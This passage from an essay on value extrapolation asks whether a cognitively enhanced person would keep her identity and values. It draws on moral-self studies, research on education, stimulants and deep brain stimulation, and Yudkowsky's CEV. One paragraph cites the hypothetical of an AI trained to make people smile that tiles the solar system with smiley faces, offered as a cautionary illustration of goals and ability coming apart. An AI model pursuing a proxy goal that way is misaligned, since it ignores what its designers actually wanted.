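DeGrazia thinks much of the alarm about identity rests on an ambiguity. People argue that an enhancement changes a person's identity, that changing someone's identity is terrible, and that the enhancement is therefore terrible. The first claim is true of what he calls narrative identity, which is a person's sense of who they are, including their central values and life story. The second is obviously true only of numerical identity. *Enhancement and Identity*, a chapter on the psychology of the debate, accepts that philosophers can separate the two kinds of identity but observes that people blur them when thinking about enhancement.

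Critics could still say that some traits are so central to a person that nobody should alter them. DeGrazia considers several candidates, including personality, intelligence and the need for sleep. His character Darian, who resembles Mara, is an intense academic with an average memory who wants genetic treatment to improve it and to let her sleep two hours less. DeGrazia points out that nobody objects when parents send children to preschool or retired people do crosswords to stay sharp. Genes and surroundings both shape intelligence through the brain, so he sees no reason to welcome one means of improving it and forbid the other. He leaves open that it may be wrong to alter a central trait for a frivolous reason, such as making yourself less intelligent because you think it would be funny.

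On this account, a person can be an author of her life story as well as its main character, and a change she chooses for her own reasons can be part of that story. If Mara has always wanted to understand more, the modest enhancement would continue her story.

*Identification with Change*, a reply to DeGrazia, uses Paul's work to argue that people have little prospect of autonomously identifying with some transformations, because they can't endorse a change as their own without knowing what they would be endorsing. This argument is stronger against the radical enhancement than the modest one. Mara has had days when everything made sense and nights when she was too tired to think, so she has some idea of what it would be like to think better. She has no such basis for imagining a mind that no human could follow. She could still choose it as an adventure, but she would then only be giving someone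 else authorship of her life story.

### What people say about a changed person

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a responsible and mild-mannered railway worker. He survived but became so impulsive and foul-tempered that people who had known him said he was "no longer Gage". Psychologists have since investigated which changes make someone seem like a different person.

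In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 if nothing about his mind had changed, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 if he had lost either all his memories or all his desires. Only the loss of his conscience took the average past the neutral midpoint of 4, to 4.8.

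In two of their other studies, people rated how much particular changes would alter someone, from 0 to 100 per cent. One group considered pills that each permanently removed a single trait. The other group imagined meeting a friend after forty years and learning how he had changed.

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill (209 people) | Changed in an old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61 | 62 |
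| Personality | 52 | 45 |
| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Basic thinking skills | not included | 38 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |

The old friend's improvements most closely match Mara's enhancement. Becoming better at planning ahead scored 39, remembering experiences more vividly scored 38, and becoming better at multitasking scored 32, while becoming cruel scored 71. By this standard, Mara could become a good deal cleverer and still seem like herself, provided her moral character stayed the same. Feldman and Wong (2025) successfully replicated the research in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*.

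Strohminger and Nichols later looked for the same pattern in real families. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, they recruited 248 people with a relative who had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or ALS. ALS served as a comparison because it mainly affects movement. Families reported the greatest loss of identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages honesty, empathy and respect for social rules, and moral change was the best predictor of that loss. Strohminger told Pacific Standard, in *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass*, that memory loss alone did not make a relative seem like someone else. This supports the findings from the imagined cases, although all of these patients were declining and Mara would be improving.

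The direction of change seems to matter. In 2015, the philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people two versions of a story like Gage's. In one, an accident makes a kind man cruel, and in the other it makes a cruel man kind. People were more inclined to say that the man had become someone else when he got worse, even though the two changes were equally large. Connectedness alone can't explain this difference, because an improvement breaks as many connections as an equally large decline.

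Strohminger and Nichols's published scores don't show the same asymmetry as clearly. When a pill removed a bad moral trait, such as psychopathy or cowardice, the average score was about 62, and when it removed a good one, such as empathy or politeness, it was about 58, so getting better altered a person slightly more. For the old friend, getting worse had the larger effect, with acquired bad moral traits scoring about 65 and acquired good ones about 60. Bad traits may have scored higher in both cases because the ones listed were more extreme. Tobia's matched stories are a better test of direction, but moral improvement by pill evidently can make someone seem very different.

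People are also wary of such changes in themselves. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people which of their traits they would be willing to enhance with drugs. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits that they considered fundamental to the self, and Strohminger and Nichols report that empathy and kindness ranked highest among these. People considered memory less fundamental and were more willing to improve it. Levine, in *the self is moral*, summarises Strohminger as saying that people would decline a pill to improve their moral character because taking it would mean abandoning themselves. But Riis and his colleagues also found that the difference could disappear when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they were instead of enhancing them. Because a slogan can sway these intuitions, they are an unreliable guide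 to which changes Mara would survive.

### Identity, or what people care about

These answers might show what identity is, or only which traits people value in one another. Gage's friends went on calling him Gage, and presumably nobody thought the accident had cancelled his debts. If losing his conscience had literally replaced Jim with somebody else, his wife would be a widow, so many participants may have meant only that he was very unlike his old self. *The moral self and moral duties* examined this by asking what moral duties people would have towards a changed patient. It concludes that similarity can't explain all the earlier findings and that the answers partly reflect beliefs about identity, but that its design couldn't fully separate similarity from identity.

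Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people keep track of one another largely to find trustworthy partners and friends, which would explain why moral traits matter so much to them. If so, the ratings reflect what other people need from Mara. Strohminger and Nichols recognise that her own view may differ, since losing all your memories might disorientate you much more than it would trouble your friends. *Putting your money where your self is* describes some evidence about how people judge changes in themselves, from a study by Gertrud Nunner-Winkler. She asked people which changes would make them see themselves as a different person. They considered their ideas of right and wrong and their sex quite important, and money and looks less important.

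People's own values also influence what they see as someone's true self. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people think a change for the better reveals someone's true self more than a change for the worse does. FORRT's replication database entry, *Value Judgments and the True Self*, records that a 2025 study found the same effect, but smaller. According to PCI Registered Reports' assessment of that study, both liberal and conservative participants also saw more of the true self in changes that agreed with their own moral and political views. But a man who becomes a conservative can't be both closer to his true self and further from it depending on who is judging. So these judgements may be good evidence of what the observer would like a person to be, but they are poor evidence of which traits that person must keep to continue existing.

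This makes it risky to train a procedure on such judgements. Its designers might accept an imagined improvement as the real Mara because they liked how she turned out. The ratings were also low for changes to the things an extrapolation is supposed to preserve. Changes to an old friend's desires and preferences scored only 31, and a pill that removed the wish to be a doctor scored 36. If the enhancement made Mara indifferent to research but left her honest and kind, her friends might say she was still the same Mara, even though present Mara might not recognise herself.

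### Whether choosing the change matters

Suppose two women exactly like Mara undergo the same enhancement. One chose it after months of thought, and the other was asleep when a well-meaning friend gave it to her. Both organisms survive, and both women keep the same memories and aims, so if one is still a continuation of the person she was before, the other is too. The woman who chose has a few extra connections to her past, since she formed an intention and carried it out, but these are minor compared with everything else the two have in common.

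Choice makes more difference to the stories the two women can tell, because one chose her enhancement and the other had it happen to her. This difference may not last. The second might come to see her new abilities as her own, and the first might later be bewildered by her decision. Strohminger and Nichols found that moral changes mattered most both after Jim's accident and after pills that people took voluntarily. They used different scales for the two and did not test choice directly, but nothing suggests that choosing a change makes it count for less.

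Consent matters a great deal to whether the friend did something wrong, but much less to whether the enhanced woman speaks for the one who consented, which was Rosati's worry about idealised advisors. If the enhancement replaced Mara's values as completely as the aliens do in Agar's example, her consent would show that nobody had wronged her, but it wouldn't make the new values hers. Mara has never agreed to undergo the improvements imagined in an extrapolation, but this alone doesn't disqualify the imagined woman from speaking for her, since that woman may still care about the same things and simply understand them better.

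## Whether greater cognitive ability leaves values in place

The enhanced woman can speak for Mara only if the enhancement leaves Mara's values alone, or changes them only by helping her understand more. CEV relies on a similar assumption, because its "thought faster" clause covers both an extra week of thought and, by a definition that Yudkowsky calls arbitrary, a brain with more neurons. An extra week just gives Mara longer to use the brain she has, but extra neurons would have to be connected to her existing brain, and nobody knows whether an engineer could add them without altering her desires.

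### Whether ability and aims can come apart

Yudkowsky's examples of failed AI suggest that ability and aims are independent. An AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. That would take enormous intelligence, and more intelligence would only help it make more of them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final aim.

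If so, a vastly cleverer Mara could still care about everything she cares about today. But the thesis concerns which minds are possible, and it doesn't follow that a particular mind would keep its aims as it became cleverer. Similarly, some people are short and heavy and others are tall and thin, yet a child who grows taller nearly always gets heavier. An AI whose designers stored its goal separately might well keep that goal as it improved, for the reasons Omohundro gave, but human beings don't store their values separately.

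Some of Mara's values may depend on her cognitive limits. Suppose she never breaks a promise, partly because she knows she is bad at judging when breaking one would do no harm. With a much better brain, she might judge such cases reliably and then find either that she still wanted to keep her word or that she had only needed the rule as a safeguard. Mara could follow this reasoning now, even if she disliked its conclusion.

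Enhancement could also change Mara's values without any reasoning on her part. Yudkowsky's essay *Changing Emotions* imagines a man who wants to spend a week as a woman, in mind as well as body. He argues that this would mean rearranging billions of neurons while keeping every intermediate stage in working order. The circuits that recorded the man's memories might no longer exist, so the woman might be unable to make sense of what he had felt. To prevent this, she would have to keep his old circuits alongside her own, in a kind of brain that has never existed. The example relies on disputed ideas about male and female brains, and a commenter who had transitioned objected that the essay treats gendered behaviour as hard-wired. But the point about memory applies to Mara either way. If an enhancement rebuilt the circuits that make a new result exciting, she might remember her late nights at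 work but no longer understand why she had stayed.

Yudkowsky thinks emotions are among the most dangerous things to alter, because someone who makes a wrong change will no longer want to reverse it.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe warn that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems often fail or backfire when we understand those systems poorly. They propose an "evolutionary optimality challenge", which is roughly the question of why evolution hasn't already made a change if it is such an improvement. Sometimes there is a good answer, because natural selection favored leaving descendants rather than proving theorems. But that should worry Mara, because a gene that made people brilliant and much less interested in having children would probably have died out. An enhancement that copied its effects would give her the brilliance she wanted, but it would also settle her decision about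 whether to have children.

Biology sometimes links ability and motivation in this way. Williams syndrome, caused by the loss of a small stretch of one chromosome, usually brings both learning difficulties and exceptional sociability. Many children with the syndrome show little fear of strangers. This doesn't show that raising ability would have similar effects, but it makes it risky to assume that an intervention in the brain will alter only one thing.

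### How much cleverer education makes people

Nobody has observed a large cognitive enhancement in a human, so the evidence is indirect. Education is the best-studied substitute. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. An extra year of education raised IQ scores (average 100, standard deviation 15) by 1.2 points in studies that adjusted for an earlier test, by 2.1 points in studies of reforms that made pupils stay at school longer, and by 5.2 points in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school.

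The largest figure comes from children who were about ten years old, and many of their tests covered things that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic. On the remaining tests, the gain was 3.8 points. The reforms are more informative about lasting ability, since researchers tested people at an average age of about 48 and found no sign that the benefit faded. In one of these reforms, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 points per year of schooling among more than 100,000 men, tested when they entered military service at 19.

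A higher test score need not mean a generally better mind. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, schooling is mainly meant to teach particular knowledge and skills, though these may also help people remember and reason, or simply take tests.

University seems to raise cognitive ability very little. Studies of higher education usually adjust for a childhood test, but such tests are imperfect. A girl who is brighter than her score at ten suggests is more likely to go to university, which will later appear to have made her brighter. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this error and for the crudeness of the adult test, using data on British people born in 1970. They estimated a gain of 0.4 IQ points per year, or about 1.2 points for a three-year degree, which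 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### What education does to values

Ralph Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, studied people from the same British cohort and estimated how their values changed when they got a degree. Comparing the same people over time rules out explanations based on anything that stays constant, such as their parents' class. Scott found that a degree reduced authoritarianism and racial prejudice and made people more right-wing about the economy.

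So among people born in 1970, a degree seems to have changed political values while hardly raising intelligence, and the small gain in intelligence probably didn't cause the change. The change in economic values may have more to do with careers, because graduates tend to earn more and have more to lose from high taxes.

Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, compared siblings who grew up in the same household and found smaller effects. She scored British people's attitudes from 1 to 5, with higher scores for egalitarian views on gender, concern for the environment and left-wing views on the economy. The table shows how far graduates' scores differed from other people's.

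| Attitude | No adjustment | Adjusted for background and earlier attitudes | Compared with siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender roles | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Environment | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Economy | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Most of the original difference between graduates and others therefore seems to come from the families that send their children to university. Simon still thinks a degree has small effects on the first two attitudes, because estimates of that size would have been statistically significant in a sample as large as the full survey. That assumes the larger sample would have produced the same estimates, which the small sample can't establish. For gender roles, the plausible range runs from about −0.08 to +0.18, so a degree may have no effect, or one as large as the estimate in the middle column.

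Simon also controlled for cognitive ability and later occupation, so her figures may leave out any change in values that came about because people were cleverer or had better jobs. They still include the influence of friends at university, which the surveys didn't measure. Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025) point out in *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?* that researchers know little about why degrees tend to make people more socially liberal.

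If students' values changed at college because they could think better, most demanding subjects should have similar effects, whereas the effects should depend on the subject if the cause was what students read and whom they met. Broćić and Miles (2021) compared the two explanations in *College and the "Culture War"*, using a survey that followed American teenagers into their twenties. Graduates in the humanities, arts and social sciences scored 0.34 standard deviations lower on concern for social order than people who had never gone to college. The difference was 0.21 for science and engineering graduates and close to zero for business and agriculture graduates. Concern for other people hardly differed by level of education.

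This pattern fits the influence of teachers and fellow students better than a general effect of ability. It isn't decisive, because some subjects may train the mind more than others, and because the survey measured concern for social order only once, at the end. Broćić and Miles controlled for many background differences, but students who chose philosophy over accounting may already have cared less about order.

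They did have repeated measurements of whether people agreed that morals are relative. Graduates in almost every subject were less inclined to agree than people with no college education, by 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations. A change across so many subjects could reflect better reasoning, or something else that most students share, such as spending several years among people who argue confidently. Either way, an extrapolated Mara who had studied longer might be more certain of her moral views than present Mara, and a procedure shouldn't treat that certainty as proof that she was right.

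Laws that keep everyone at school longer avoid some of these problems, because pupils don't choose the extra year. *Education and Political Engagement* (Le and Nguyen, 2019) studied such reforms in 39 countries. More schooling increased people's interest in politics, their political knowledge and their support for political freedoms, but did not move them to the left or the right. *The effect of education on religion* (Hungerman, 2014) found that an extra year of compulsory schooling in Canada made people about four percentage points less likely to identify with any religion.

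What schools teach seems to matter as well as how long pupils stay. Lindskog and Carelli (2024) examined reforms in 15 European countries, taking account of the curriculum and teachers' convictions. They concluded that a regime's ideology and pupils' personal contacts influence how strongly education affects support for autocratic leaders. Haftel and Solodoch found that reforms in 21 countries made people more favourable to the United Nations and other international organisations. Judging by textbooks and curricula, this came mainly from socialisation into cosmopolitan values, with information and economic self-interest playing a smaller part. Someone extrapolating a pupil's values through more years of education would therefore have to decide what kind of schooling to assume.

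Schooling can change traits that no teacher set out to change. *The effect of compulsory education on non-cognitive skills* (2025) compared people in four low- and middle-income countries who had faced different school-leaving rules. Longer compulsory education made people more open to experience, but also less patient, less emotionally stable and less willing to take risks. The data come from a single round of surveys, so other differences between age groups may explain part of this. If the result is right, it is a reason to worry about Mara's enhancement, because a person who becomes less patient may abandon long projects without deciding that they were worthless.

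None of these studies isolates the effect of ability. An extra year at school brings knowledge, new friends and better job prospects along with a few IQ points, and the evidence suggests that teaching and company cause much of the change in values. This mildly supports the view that ability merely serves the values people already have. But the gains in ability were too small to show much about an enhancement that would make Mara as quick as the most gifted people alive, let alone one that continued for decades.

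### Stimulants

Drugs act on the brain without teaching anything, so they avoid the problem of the curriculum. The usual candidates are methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, and modafinil, which keeps people awake. In healthy people, these drugs seem to affect motivation at least as much as ability.

For *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers all three drugs and a placebo. The volunteers had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items they could without exceeding a weight limit, a kind of problem that quickly becomes very hard. On the drugs, they worked longer and tried more combinations, but their choices were more haphazard and their knapsacks were worth less on average.

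An earlier experiment by Nora Volkow and colleagues, published in 2004, suggests why people try harder. Volunteers found arithmetic more interesting after taking methylphenidate than after taking a placebo. The more the drug raised dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, the more interested they were. Someone who took such a drug to get through a dull report might finish sooner because, for a few hours, the report no longer seemed dull.

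If Mara's enhancement worked like this, it would mainly change what she wanted to do, even if everyone said it made her cleverer. It might suit her present aims well, since she already likes hard problems. It could equally make her happy to spend the evening reorganising her files. But these experiments concern a few hours' interest in a task, and they don't show that years of treatment would change what a person values in life.

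### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a particular part of the brain, most often to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. It does not make people cleverer, but it is one of the few lasting brain interventions that doctors can switch on and off, and patients can report any changes in their aims.

Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients with Parkinson's disease before and after the operation. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), they report that the patients could move much better afterwards, but many felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and some had lost interest in their work or had trouble in their marriages.

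In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a more extreme case. A Dutch patient became manic when his stimulator was on, and couldn't judge his own situation. With it off, he was lucid but so disabled that he was confined to bed. His doctors gave authority to his lucid judgment, so they switched the stimulator off and asked him to choose. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital, even though he would again be unable to judge his own situation. Like Mara, he accepted a change in himself for the sake of the life it would allow, but he had already experienced both states.

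Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argue in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018) that philosophers have built a large debate on very few studies of patients, and have often treated striking cases as typical. They don't claim that the changes never happen. Even when a patient does change, the electrodes may not be responsible. Parkinson's disease can itself cause apathy, and so can a reduction in dopamine medication, which doctors often make after the operation. A man who can suddenly walk again may also quarrel with the wife who has looked after him for ten years, simply because both now have to live differently.

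Families who say a patient has changed may therefore be right, even if they don't know what caused the change. The best comparison is between the same patient with the stimulator on and off, but even this detects only effects that start and stop with the current.

### Telling better understanding from side effects

Suppose that after her enhancement, Mara loses interest in having a child. She may have understood something about parenthood, or about herself, that she had missed. Or the treatment may have dulled her capacity for attachment, in which case her explanation for the change could be a rationalisation that her new intelligence makes very convincing. Yudkowsky ends *Changing Emotions* by asking what separates good emotional changes from bad ones, and doesn't answer. Knowing what caused a change wouldn't fully settle whether it was good, since a side effect might be welcome. If the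 treatment happened to make Fred less hateful, he would get something he had always wanted. But the cause matters for CEV, because the "thought faster" clause is supposed to capture what people would conclude by thinking better.

Timing would be some evidence of whether a change in values came from a side effect or from better understanding. A side effect can appear as soon as the treatment starts working, whereas understanding usually comes only after a person has had time to think. If doctors could switch the treatment off, they could also see whether the change remained. A mathematician who finds a proof after three cups of coffee still accepts it the next morning. If Mara's interest in children came back within hours after doctors switched off the treatment, she probably hadn't lost it through reasoning. A change that lasted would be less reliable evidence of reasoning, because it might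 just be a habit.

Researchers could also compare people who took the drug and became no cleverer with those whose ability rose. If both groups' values changed equally, extra ability could not be the reason. Researchers could compare methods too. Suppose a drug, an implant and years of training all raised ability by the same amount. If people with similar starting values reached similar conclusions whichever method they used, better understanding would be the likelier explanation. If people who had the implant became solitary and people who took the drug became ambitious, the treatments themselves would probably be the cause.

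The most direct test would use Mara's reasons. Before the treatment, researchers would record several times what she valued and why, including her attachments to particular people, to allow for ordinary drift. Afterwards, unenhanced people who shared her old values would read her new arguments. Their agreement alone would be weak evidence, since someone that clever could probably persuade them of anything. So the researchers should also ask her to argue as well as she could for the opposite conclusion, without telling the readers which one she believed. If the readers found both cases equally persuasive, her skill at arguing would explain their agreement better than her insight would.

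This could work for the modest enhancement, because Mara could presumably explain its results to her colleagues. After decades of the radical enhancement, no unenhanced reader could follow her arguments, and she might not be able to follow them herself if doctors switched it off.

A procedure that only imagines a cleverer Mara has more freedom, because it can leave out a drug's side effects. Yudkowsky limits the clause to "straightforward transforms" of the way a person already thinks, which would exclude an improvement that blunted her affections. The designers could begin with the most literal reading and give the imagined Mara her present brain and more time. They could then add computing power gradually and check whether her conclusions changed before she had considered any new reason. But if the same circuits produce both her reasoning and her attachments, the designers would have to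 decide how her attachments should work in the larger mind, and that decision would already be partly about what she values.
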